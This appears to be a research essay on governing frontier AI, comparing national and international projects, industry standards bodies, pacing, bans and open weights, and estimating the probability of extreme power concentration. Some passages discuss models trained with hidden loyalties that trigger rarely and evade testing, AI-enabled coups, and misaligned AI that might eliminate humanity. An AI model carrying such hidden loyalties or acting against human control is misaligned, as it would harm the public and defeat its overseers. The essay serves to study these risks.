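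A single project would end competition between American companies, although teams inside it could still race each other for chips and promotion. A government could instead keep the companies separate and slow them with rules. Rivalry also sometimes makes developers more careful, because each has a reason to look for faults in the others' systems.

Hadshar and Davidson point out that a faster American project might widen its lead over China and so have less need to hurry, but that China might speed up in response. The project might also not be faster, because a merger adds bureaucracy and removes competitive pressure.

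Security is the best argument for a merger. If each of three companies has an independent 20% chance of losing its model weights to a spy this year, the chance that at least one does is 49%. A single project with the same security would have a 20% chance. But a national project would probably employ more people than any one company and attract more spies. If that raised its chance to 35%, about half the advantage would disappear. The government could also give several companies military-grade protection without merging them.

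One compromise would centralise only the first stage of training, which uses the most data and a lot of compute. A single project would run this stage and have no right to sell anything. Several companies would then adapt its model and compete for customers. The project couldn't charge monopoly prices or use profits for lobbying. But its staff would still have the newest model before anyone else, so somebody would have to check that they weren't using it for their own ends.

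The outcome of a national project depends mostly on who runs the country. A careful government could use the project's lead to test its systems for months. Under a careless one, the project might be worse than the companies it replaced, and a leader who wanted to stay in power would have all the best AI in one place. Hadshar and Davidson therefore think researchers should work on improving either arrangement rather than trying to make a merger more likely.

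### An international project

Several governments could share control of one AGI project so that no single leader commands it. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, William MacAskill thinks most of the benefit would come from giving the project a monopoly on AGI, in law or in practice, and from making it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. He models the project on Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, though he isn't confident in every part of his proposal. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty in plain English.

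Intelsat worked partly because the United States led it and the other members still gained something. The American share began at 61%, and a later agreement capped any member's vote at 40%. The voting rule matters a lot for AGI too. If the leading country has 52% of the votes and a simple majority decides, the other members can advise but can't block anything. If training a more capable model takes two-thirds, the leading country needs allies with another 15%. This is one of the most useful checks an arrangement can offer, because a careless leader would have to persuade someone else before going ahead.

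Voting gives members little control if the host country can send soldiers to the data centre. Members could reduce this danger by spreading the computers over several countries and requiring staff from more than one country to approve any change to the model. This would slow the project and give spies more places to attack.

A successful project might also become more powerful than its members. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that, after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice without anyone planning it. The voting rules that members wrote for a technical project would then determine much of what happened to everyone, including people in countries that never joined.

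Time is probably the biggest obstacle. Intelsat's members needed nearly nine years to replace their interim agreement with a permanent one, while some forecasters expect AI to take over AI research in 2027. Including China would also take far more trust than the US and Chinese governments have now, and without China the project would still be racing a rival.

### Several companies under common rules

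The heads of the three leading AI companies have each proposed a regulator. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) finds that Amodei, Hassabis and Altman all want outsiders to test frontier models before release and the United States to take the lead. They disagree about who should have final authority.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls for binding rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, with an agency that could block releases from the day it opened. Anthropic later sent members of Congress a draft bill that covers more than releases. According to The Information, it would let the Commerce Department stop a company from training or using a model that could cause more than $1 billion of damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. It would also require companies to get at least two independent safety assessments a year. Altman proposes an international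 forum that would certify companies and countries, and those without certification would lose access to frontier models and markets.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis suggests a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American stockbrokers pay for and the government supervises. Developers would at first submit models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, every frontier model, open or closed, would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the United States, wherever it came from. The board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Smaller developers would be exempt.

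OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Google and Anthropic on an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies plan to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by early 2027. They first wanted federal oversight, but The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they are now going ahead without it. The White House had drafted an order for a public-private regulator but dropped the idea after Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed new rules. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

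The authority would support outside testing before release and independent evaluators who work inside the laboratories. It would also set rules for reporting incidents, certify auditors, and spell out what companies must do to keep their existing safety promises. Its founders still disagree about whether it should run its own tests. Meta and many open-weight developers will probably be outside the first round of assessments.

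Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody has yet set out how the authority would enforce anything. The comparison with FINRA is weakest here. Brokers who deal with the American public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine them or ban them from the industry. A federal agency must approve most changes to FINRA's rules. An AI company that disliked the new authority's findings could apparently leave.

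Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. They can afford lawyers and safety teams that a start-up can't. An exemption for smaller developers would address part of this complaint, but the authority would decide which models count as frontier, so its founders would be classifying their competitors' models. Giving outsiders seats on the board would help only if they could outvote the companies that fund the authority.

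Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the voluntary accord between the White House and AI companies as a step towards self-regulation, but thinks other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. One is who decides which auditors are good enough. The new authority could decide, although the companies would then be helping to choose their own auditors.

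### The call to pace development

Testing each model still lets developers go as fast as the tests allow. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026).

The statement is more modest than much of the coverage suggested. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes its warning that AI could soon improve faster than people can understand or control it, and that society may need "the option to buy time". The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet. People who disagree about the danger can therefore all sign it, as long as they want a slowdown to be possible.

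In September a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) called on the laboratories to negotiate a pacing agreement immediately and let third parties verify it, because laws would probably come too late. But competitors that agree to limit what they produce may break antitrust law, so the companies would probably want the government's permission first.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the government could require American companies to pace themselves now, with almost no preparation. The government would start with a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally, and later switch to measures that work better but are harder to run. A pause that bound only American companies would shorten their lead over China. If that lead is six months, a four-month pause would leave two. Whether the pause is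 worthwhile depends on what the companies learn about safety during it.

The stopping point would be easier to enforce if everyone agreed on it beforehand. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare it with the rule that stock exchanges use to stop trading when prices fall by an amount fixed in advance, so that nobody has to decide during a panic. An AI version might halt training when a model could do a given share of a company's research without help.

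### What careful developers can do about careless ones

Common rules take time to establish, and some developers may ignore them. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who later joined Anthropic, compares AI development to a race through a minefield in which one explosion could endanger every runner. Careful runners have to go slowly enough not to set off a mine, but quickly enough that careless ones don't get far ahead. He hopes the careful will always have enough combined power to stop the others from deploying misaligned AI, or to stop that AI from causing a catastrophe.

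AI developers could work on alignment and share the methods that succeed, while guarding their weights. They could test for dangerous aims and show the results to skeptics. Two companies that both prefer to go slowly could make a deal or merge. Developers could also use AI they trust for defence, for instance to repair software before attackers find its weaknesses, as Anthropic did when it restricted Mythos. And they could help governments detect dangerous projects and stop them, first with sanctions and, in an extreme case, with cyberattacks or military force.

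Karnofsky expects rules to develop in stages. Leading companies would first promise not to build or release a system that fails certain tests, newcomers would feel pressure to do the same, and governments would eventually put the promise into laws and treaties. This process can go wrong, as when Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment before any law required it.

Voluntary care might not be enough, even if safety took little extra work. Karnofsky imagines that a safe system takes 10% more work than a dangerous one. If ten developers each had an independent 90% chance of doing that extra work, the chance that all ten would do it would be 35%.

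Karnofsky says less about why some actors are careless. A demonstration may change the mind of a less-informed actor, but it may also convince one with different motives that AI is worth stealing. Containing that actor takes chips, laws or force. A coalition strong enough to contain everyone else could also rule them, and its members would decide for themselves who counted as careless. Karnofsky's plan is therefore much safer if the coalition includes governments that answer to courts and voters.

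### Cotra's two rules

Cotra looks for ways to limit a leading company's power without forcing its rivals to keep pace. She is interested in requiring a company to sell any model it uses internally to anyone who wants to buy it. A second rule would require the company to train its models to obey the law rather than the company, and to have internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train them differently.

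The sales rule would stop a company from keeping the benefits of an intelligence explosion to itself. Suppose a new model makes research ten times as fast. If only its developer can use it, the developer makes 30 months of ordinary progress in three months, while its rivals make three months of progress. If the rivals can buy it too, everybody speeds up and the gap in ability stays roughly the same, although the company with the most chips can still run more copies.

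To check the rule, an inspector would need to list every model running in the company's owned or rented data centres and confirm that the public product used the same weights as the model staff were using. The company could still evade the rule by charging a price nobody could pay or by offering very little capacity, so a regulator would have to watch prices and volumes, as it does with electricity companies. Developers also train many experimental versions, so a practical rule would need a threshold, such as covering only models that do more than 1% of the company's research.

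Cotra's rule conflicts with careful releases like that of Mythos Preview, because Anthropic would have had to sell the model to attackers as well or stop using it. A weaker version could limit the required sales to vetted buyers, including direct rivals, universities and the legislature. But whoever did the vetting could favour their friends.

The obedience rule is harder to check, because a hidden loyalty might appear only in rare situations. If one request in a million triggers it, a tester who tries 100,000 random requests has less than a 10% chance of finding it. Inspectors would therefore have to examine the training data, the behaviour that training rewarded and a complete record of who changed what. They would also have to protect that record from the executives they were checking, and test whether the model refused illegal orders that seemed to come from the chief executive.

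"The law" can also mean different things. A model that obeys whatever the president says the law is would make an executive coup easier. The rule would protect against a coup only if models also followed court rulings against the government, and only while the courts were independent. This matters more if, as one reader of Cotra's essay thinks, the government is more likely than a company to control the details of what AI systems aim at.

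### Open global investment

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a model that builds on existing companies. One or more companies would develop AGI and let people and governments around the world buy shares. These companies would have stronger corporate governance than ordinary ones and follow safety rules set by a government, which would promise not to seize them. Countries could add international agreements where they wanted. Bostrom considers today's arrangements an imperfect version of this model. He offers it for comparison with other options and doesn't claim high confidence in it.

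An advantage of owning part of a rival is that it relies on laws that courts have tested for generations. It might also reduce enmity, because an investor who owns part of a rival loses less if the rival wins. Google, for example, owns part of Anthropic. In the race model with a lead of 0.2, a fall in the follower's enmity from 1 to 0.8 would let the leader raise its safety level only slightly, from 0.2 to 0.25.

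However, shares don't always bring control. Anyone can now buy part of Anthropic, but its founders can outvote the other shareholders on most questions. Wide ownership would spread the profits, mostly to people who can afford shares, but a few people would still make the decisions. And if a company became more powerful than the courts, shareholders couldn't enforce their rights. The promise not to seize companies would also make a government slower to take over a reckless one. So Bostrom's model looks best if AI arrives gradually enough for shareholders and governments to react.

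### Wide release of weights

Publishing the weights of the best models would make it very hard for anyone to monopolise them. Researchers everywhere could look for hidden loyalties in them, and customers wouldn't lose access whenever a company or government changed its mind. But some people would still have far more control than others, because those with the most chips could run the most copies, and most people couldn't run the largest models at all.

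The danger grows with the number of users. If 1,000 groups could run a dangerous model and each had an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 63%. Defenders would have the same model, but they would need time to protect everything an attacker could reach.

Developers can be open about some things without publishing weights. Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, says openness about safety methods and goals is plausibly good, but warns that openness about code and science could make the race between developers closer just when advanced AI arrives. A developer could therefore publish its safety research and its models' intended values while keeping the weights private. That would make the developer easier to judge, but wouldn't stop it from becoming too powerful.

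### A ban until safety is shown

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) newsletter reported over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. The prohibition would end only with "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that people could build superintelligence safely and controllably.

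These conditions put the burden of proof on developers, who can now usually go ahead unless someone shows that their system is dangerous. But the statement doesn't specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. A government could choose friendly experts in order to restart early, or demand an unattainable level of agreement because it feared change. A ban would also have to begin well before superintelligence, because AI that can automate AI research might lead to superintelligence very quickly.

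Enforcement is the hardest part of such arrangements. Anthropic has suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause development, loosely modeled on the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the company thinks the leading laboratories would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted there, doubts that the call is genuine and thinks Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to keep going at full speed.

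It is encouraging that the United States and the Soviet Union, despite their distrust, agreed in 1987 to inspections of each other's missile bases, as Rosenbacke and colleagues note. Limits on AI would be harder to verify than limits on missiles, which inspectors can count, because a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one answering customers' questions. Inspectors would have to track most of the world's advanced chips and check what they were being used for. This is possible for now because few factories make the chips. But if better methods cut the chips needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,200 in four years and could be hidden in many more places.

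A ban limits everyone's power while it holds, including a careful group's. It also raises the reward for cheating, since a secret project would face no open competition. So a ban works well against careless companies that obey the law, but much less well against an ill-intentioned government with its own chips.

### Fewer projects or more

Most of these choices come down to a conflict between two dangers. With fewer projects, developers race less but a few people gain more power. Let d be the chance that carelessness causes a disaster, and s the chance that somebody seizes or abuses control if there is no disaster. The chance of avoiding both is

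(1 − d)(1 − s).

Reducing the chance of disaster by ten percentage points justifies much more concentration of power when disaster is likely than when it is unlikely. Suppose keeping several companies separate would bring a 20% chance of disaster and a 10% chance of a seizure of power, which leaves a 72% chance of avoiding both. A merger that cut the chance of disaster to 10% would be worthwhile only if the chance of a seizure stayed below 20%. If the chance of disaster were instead 80% and the merger cut it to 70%, the merger would be worthwhile as long as the chance of a seizure stayed below 40%.

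The next table extends this to four arrangements and gives the chance that each avoids both disaster and a seizure of power. The figures are based on guesses that, compared with an unregulated race, common rules would remove 20% of the chance of disaster, a national project 30% and an international project 35%. They are also based on guesses that a seizure of power would be 70% as likely in an international project as in a national one, and 30% as likely with several companies.

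| Chance of disaster in an unregulated race, and of a seizure in a national project | Unregulated race | Common rules | National project | International project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% and 10% | 39% | 50% | 52% | 57% |
| 20% and 40% | 70% | 74% | 52% | 63% |
| 60% and 40% | 35% | 46% | 35% | 44% |

The national project does better than several companies under common rules only when disaster is likely and a seizure of power isn't, and even then the international project does better. The case for a national project is therefore strongest when an international project is impossible, spies are the main danger, and the government in charge has strong courts and a careful leader. If a seizure of power is the larger danger, several companies under common rules do best. When both dangers are large, the two leading arrangements are so close that small changes in the guesses would reverse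 their order.

A ban looks best when disaster is likely and inspectors can find most of the chips. Suppose the first row of the table applies, and a ban that held would give a 90% chance of avoiding both dangers, but one that failed would give only 30%, because the developers who ignored it would be the least careful. The ban would then beat the international project if it had more than about a 45% chance of holding, and it would beat common rules if that chance were more than about 35%. If both dangers were small, people who would benefit from having AI sooner would have a good reason to object to the delay.

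Open global investment works best when the dangers of a power seizure and of accidents or misuse are both small, and the main problem is sharing the profits. If a power seizure is likely but accidents and misuse are not, releasing model weights widely is the best arrangement. Accidents and misuse may be unlikely with many of today's models, but that becomes harder to believe as models get better at attacking computers or designing weapons.

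Uncertainty about the dangers is also a reason to prefer arrangements that people can change later. Governments can tighten common rules, turn them into a ban, or use them as the basis for an international project. Splitting up a national project would be much harder once its leaders depended on it for power, and nobody can take back published model weights. For 2027, the most useful step is probably to give the planned Standards Authority what it lacks, starting with compulsory membership, a government body above it, and the power to stop a training run.

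## Combine the judgements into a probability

Anyone choosing between these arrangements, or deciding whether to help a careful company, needs some idea of how likely each outcome is. Two common ways to estimate this are to list the routes to an outcome and add up their chances, or to list the steps that must all go right and multiply their chances. Either calculation takes a few minutes and can be wrong by a factor of two even if every input looks reasonable.

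### Adding up the routes to rule by a few

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, Torges (2026) adds up the probabilities of the routes by which a very small group could take control of humanity's future, and gets about 23%. He assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that somebody solves alignment in time. A very small group means fewer than about 25 people, counting all the members of a coalition. The group is in control if it can choose the long-run direction of civilisation and nobody can remove it. That includes a group that sets the goals of the AI systems running the world and then steps back. Torges leaves out cases where power concentrates without anyone deliberately seizing it.

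He considers the leaders of the most advanced autocracy, the most advanced democracy and the frontier AI companies, as well as coalitions between them. He gives each route a probability range, based on his gut feeling and on a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings. For an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, the range is 2–10%. He adds the midpoints of the ranges to get the total, so this route contributes six percentage points. He thinks routes he didn't analyse might bring the total to around 25%.

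Adding the probabilities is reasonable because only one group can end up with permanent control of everything, as long as no case counts under two routes. Using the midpoints is harder to defend. If Torges thought the chance for the autocracy was as likely to be between 2% and 4% as between 4% and 10%, his average would be about 5%, not the midpoint of 6%. If all his ranges were similarly lopsided, the total would be about 19%. He acknowledges that the total could reasonably be a few points lower.

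Routes that involve only company leaders add up to about 8%, which leaves roughly 15 points for routes that involve a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies and a democratic leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Torges's main reason for rating company-only routes as less likely is that a company would first have to overcome its own government, which would probably notice its growing power and could stop it. In June, one order from the Commerce Department was enough to take Anthropic's best models off the market, which supports his argument. An autocrat already controls the army firmly and faces few checks at home, but starts out behind in AI.

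The autocracy's probability also depends on when superintelligence arrives. Torges expects industrial capacity to matter more if it takes a long time, and thinks this would favour autocracies because they save more and have fewer regulatory barriers. Suppose the autocracy's chance is 3% if superintelligence arrives before 2035 and 9% if it arrives later. Two people who accept these figures can still reach different estimates if they disagree about timing. Somebody who thinks both periods equally likely gets 6%, while somebody who is 80% sure of the earlier one gets 4.2%.

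### One guess behind nearly every route

Someone who controls a country doesn't necessarily control the world. Torges accounts for this with a single figure, a 70% chance that a country gains a decisive strategic advantage. He applies it to every route except a deal between the leaders of the most powerful states, who wouldn't need to defeat one another.

Halving the 70% to 35% would therefore roughly halve most of his estimates. The midpoint for the autocracy would fall from 6% to 3%. If the deal between leaders contributed two of the 23 points, which is only a guess, the other 21 would fall to 10.5 and the total to 12.5%. The deal might become more likely if no country expected to win outright, so the total could stay above 12.5%. If a decisive advantage were certain, the total would rise to 32%.

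An error in the 70% also doesn't average out, because it shifts the estimates for nearly all the routes in the same direction. If Torges had guessed this step separately for each route, some guesses would probably have been too high and others too low.

Torges is fairly uncertain about the 70%, and there are reasons to try a lower figure. 80,000 Hours points out that if automating AI research speeds it up only slightly, no developer may be able to get and keep a big lead. It cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive progress within two years of human-level AI. AI has become far better at AI research since then, so the same people might well give a higher number today. A country could also gain a decisive advantage more slowly, through its industry. Still, 35% seems about as defensible as 70%.

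### What 23% means for a careful group

None of the 23% counts as control by a careful group, because a careful group answers to others and nobody could remove these rulers. The other 77% also includes worlds without careful control, such as those in which several careless companies share the market or an elected government makes bad decisions that voters can later punish.

Assuming solved alignment also removes much of the reason to want careful developers in the first place. To put it back, suppose there is a 90% chance of superintelligence this century and, if it arrives, a 60% chance that somebody solves alignment in time. The chance that a tiny group ends up in control is then

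0.9 × 0.6 × 0.23 = 0.12, or 12%.

There is also a 36% chance of a superintelligence that doesn't reliably do what anyone intends. More careful developers would mainly reduce that chance, but some of the cases where they prevented this outcome could instead end in rule by a tiny group. If they raised the chance of solving alignment from 60% to 80%, the chance of rule by a tiny group would rise from 12% to about 17%, even though the world would be safer overall.

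### Multiplying the steps for a careful company

Several things have to go right for a careful company to keep control, so estimating the chance of that seems to require multiplying probabilities. Each illustrative number below is the chance that a step succeeds if all the earlier ones have.

| Step | Chance | Chance of getting this far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company leads when AI becomes powerful enough to matter most | 0.6 | 60% |
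| It keeps its model weights from thieves and rivals | 0.7 | 42% |
| No state displaces it | 0.5 | 21% |
| It stays careful | 0.6 | 13% |

Every step has a probability of at least 0.5, but multiplying them gives only about 13%. Even if every step had a probability of 0.8, the result would be 41%. Small disagreements matter too, since lowering each number in the table by 0.1 gives 6% and raising each by 0.1 gives 24%. Nobody can judge these probabilities to within 0.1, so the result is better reported as "perhaps 5% to 25%" than as 12.6%.

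Some of these inputs are easy to challenge, such as the 0.5 for the third step. The chance of a full US government takeover by the end of 2028 is perhaps 5 to 10%, which seems to suggest about 0.9 for that step and would nearly double the answer. The 0.5 makes sense only if officials become much more likely to step in once a company has something close to superintelligence, or if the step also covers partial takeovers and foreign states. Anyone who gives a number should also give the period and events it covers, or two people may argue about 0.5 and 0.9 when they mean different things.

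We can update a step on new evidence in a fairly disciplined way. Suppose we start with a 60% chance that a company will stay careful, and it then drops a promise to pause. Suppose also that a company that will become careless is twice as likely to do this as one that will stay careful. The odds of staying careful were 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. The news halves them to 0.75 to 1, a chance of about 43%, and the probability for the whole chain falls to 9%. Someone who thinks careful companies drop unworkable promises as often as careless ones would keep the 60%.

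### When one step affects another

It is tempting to estimate each step separately and then multiply, but the steps have common causes. Suppose the world is equally likely to turn out calm or tense. In a calm world each of the four steps has a 0.9 chance of success. In a tense one, with more spies, a closer race and nervous governments, each has a 0.5 chance. Averaged over both worlds every step has a 0.7 chance, and multiplying four of those gives 24%. The correct answer is the average of the two worlds' results:

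(0.9⁴ + 0.5⁴) / 2 = 0.36, or 36%.

The difference arises because early successes are evidence that the world is calm. Someone who updated after each success would give the four steps chances of about 0.70, 0.76, 0.81 and 0.84, which multiply to 36%. So when steps share a cause like this, later steps should usually get higher probabilities than they would if considered alone.

Success at one step can also make another harder. The leading company has the most valuable weights to steal and is the most likely to worry its government. It may also have taken the lead by skimping on precautions. If leading reduced its chance of staying careful from 0.6 to 0.4, the combined probability would be 8% instead of 13%. The evidence on competition makes this a serious possibility, so correlation between the steps doesn't necessarily raise the combined probability.

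### Careful control by other routes

The chain covers only one way for careful people to end up in control. If the company never leads, the leader might be another careful company. A state that displaces the company might be careful too, or might place the company's work under an international project with good rules. And a theft doesn't always end the company's lead, since a thief with few chips may stay far behind.

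The next table follows every branch of the chain to its end. The first column of percentages comes from the four original numbers. The second contains new guesses about whether careful people would end up in control anyway.

| What happens to the company | Chance | Careful people in control anyway | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It never leads | 40% | 15% | 6.0 points |
| It leads but loses its weights | 18% | 40% | 7.2 points |
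| It keeps its weights but a state displaces it | 21% | 30% | 6.3 points |
| It keeps control but stops being careful | 8.4% | 10% | 0.8 points |
| It keeps control and stays careful | 12.6% | 100% | 12.6 points |
| Total | 100% | | 32.9 points |

The chance of careful control rises from 13% to 33%, although none of the four original numbers has changed. Halving the guesses for the first four rows would still leave the total ten points above the chain's answer. If most of the chance of careful control lies outside one company, people deciding where to help may do more good by improving governments' expertise or the rules for all developers than by helping that company win.

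To keep control, any company, careful or careless, must lead, keep its weights and avoid being displaced by a state. Most of the ways it can fail at these steps have little to do with how careful it is. So, as the table shows, a 13% chance that a careful company keeps control doesn't imply an 87% chance that careless people will have it.

### How splitting a claim changes the answer

The number of steps in a chain is partly a matter of taste. "It keeps its weights" could be split into six steps, in which the company resists foreign hackers, criminals, disloyal staff, careless suppliers, court orders and its own board's wish to publish. Many people would give each step a 90% chance, which sounds confident, but the product is 53%, well below the 70% in the original chain. Six equal steps would each need about 94% to give 70%, and few people can intuitively distinguish 90% from 94%.

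The election forecaster Nate Silver made this mistake in August 2015. He listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won, which doesn't by itself prove that 2% was wrong. But a candidate who had survived four stages would clearly have been stronger than most people thought, and should have had a much better than even chance at the fifth. Yudkowsky later named this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

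Adding up routes tends to produce the opposite error, a total that is too high. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler found in the 1990s that people's estimates for specific causes of death added up to more than their estimate for the broader category, such as natural causes. Once somebody has described a route in detail, 0.1% feels dismissive, so people give it 1% or 2%. Ten such routes add up to 10% or 20%. Torges partly avoids this by leaving out actors he considers unlikely, such as terrorist groups and individual officers, but his total could still be too high for this reason.

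Multiplying steps to estimate a hoped-for outcome and adding routes to estimate a feared one therefore exaggerates the danger twice. Doing the reverse would make the future look too safe. One check is to guess the chance of the whole outcome before listing any steps or routes, and then compare the guess with the calculated result. If the guess is 30% and the chain of steps gives 5%, one of them needs to change, and sometimes it is the chain's result. Estimating the chance of every possible outcome and making them add up to 100%, as in the table of branches, catches many of the same mistakes.

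### Other published estimates

Other published estimates aren't directly comparable with Torges's because they are about different events. Tom Davidson has put the chance of a coup carried out with AI at 10% over the next 30 years, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander describes a "point of no return", after which people could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 20% chance that the first AI systems to pass this point will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't eliminate humanity, he gives a 30% chance that something else permanently limits what humanity can achieve.

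| Estimate | Outcome | What it assumes | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Torges | Fewer than 25 people control humanity's future | Superintelligence this century and solved alignment | About 23% |
| Davidson, on The Cognitive Revolution | A coup using AI within 30 years | No stated condition | 10% |
| Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten | The first AI systems that people can't stop want to eliminate humanity | Companies' present safety efforts | 20% |
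| Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten | Something else permanently limits humanity's potential | Those AI systems don't eliminate humanity | 30% |

Davidson's 10% is for seizing a country. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) suggests that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to take over the leading country first, so world control would be a further step. Multiplying Davidson's 10% by Torges's 70% for that step gives 7%. That is less than the 12% we get by removing Torges's assumptions, but Torges counts the whole century and includes autocrats who already rule their countries and need no coup.

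Alexander's two numbers imply a 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% chance that humanity survives but loses much of its potential, assuming that any AI that wants to eliminate humanity succeeds. This is almost the same as Torges's 23%, but only by coincidence. Alexander includes nuclear war, engineered diseases and partly misaligned AI, but leaves out many of the dictators Torges counts, because he thinks things would probably go fine even after most successful coups.

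Alexander and Torges agree that governments are the greater worry. Alexander can't come up with a plausible scenario for a company coup, because the chief executive, alignment researchers and security staff would all have to conspire. He compares it to a hospital boss getting doctors to kill political enemies through deliberate medical errors. This somewhat supports Torges's ranking, but the comparison weakens as AI replaces the people who would have to join the plot.

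Some writers give no usable number. 80,000 Hours calls the probability of extreme power concentration only "high enough to be very concerning". According to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted that the race to build superhuman AI would end in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Without separate odds for the two outcomes, that prediction can't be compared with Torges's estimate, because Torges assumes alignment is solved, which rules out the extinction case.

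Small changes in a survey's wording can change the answers a lot. The researchers in the 2023 survey gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they didn't give even odds that AI could fully automate every occupation until 2116. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, so most of this 69-year difference probably comes from how people think about tasks and jobs. A survey on who will control AI would have to define "control" at least as carefully as Torges does and ask the question in more than one way.

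Alexander thinks care lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 20 percentage points, comparing an excellent alignment team that has years and plenty of compute with a mediocre one that its company treats as an afterthought. If better arrangements raised the chance of careful control from 13% to 33%, the overall risk would fall by about four percentage points (20% of 20).
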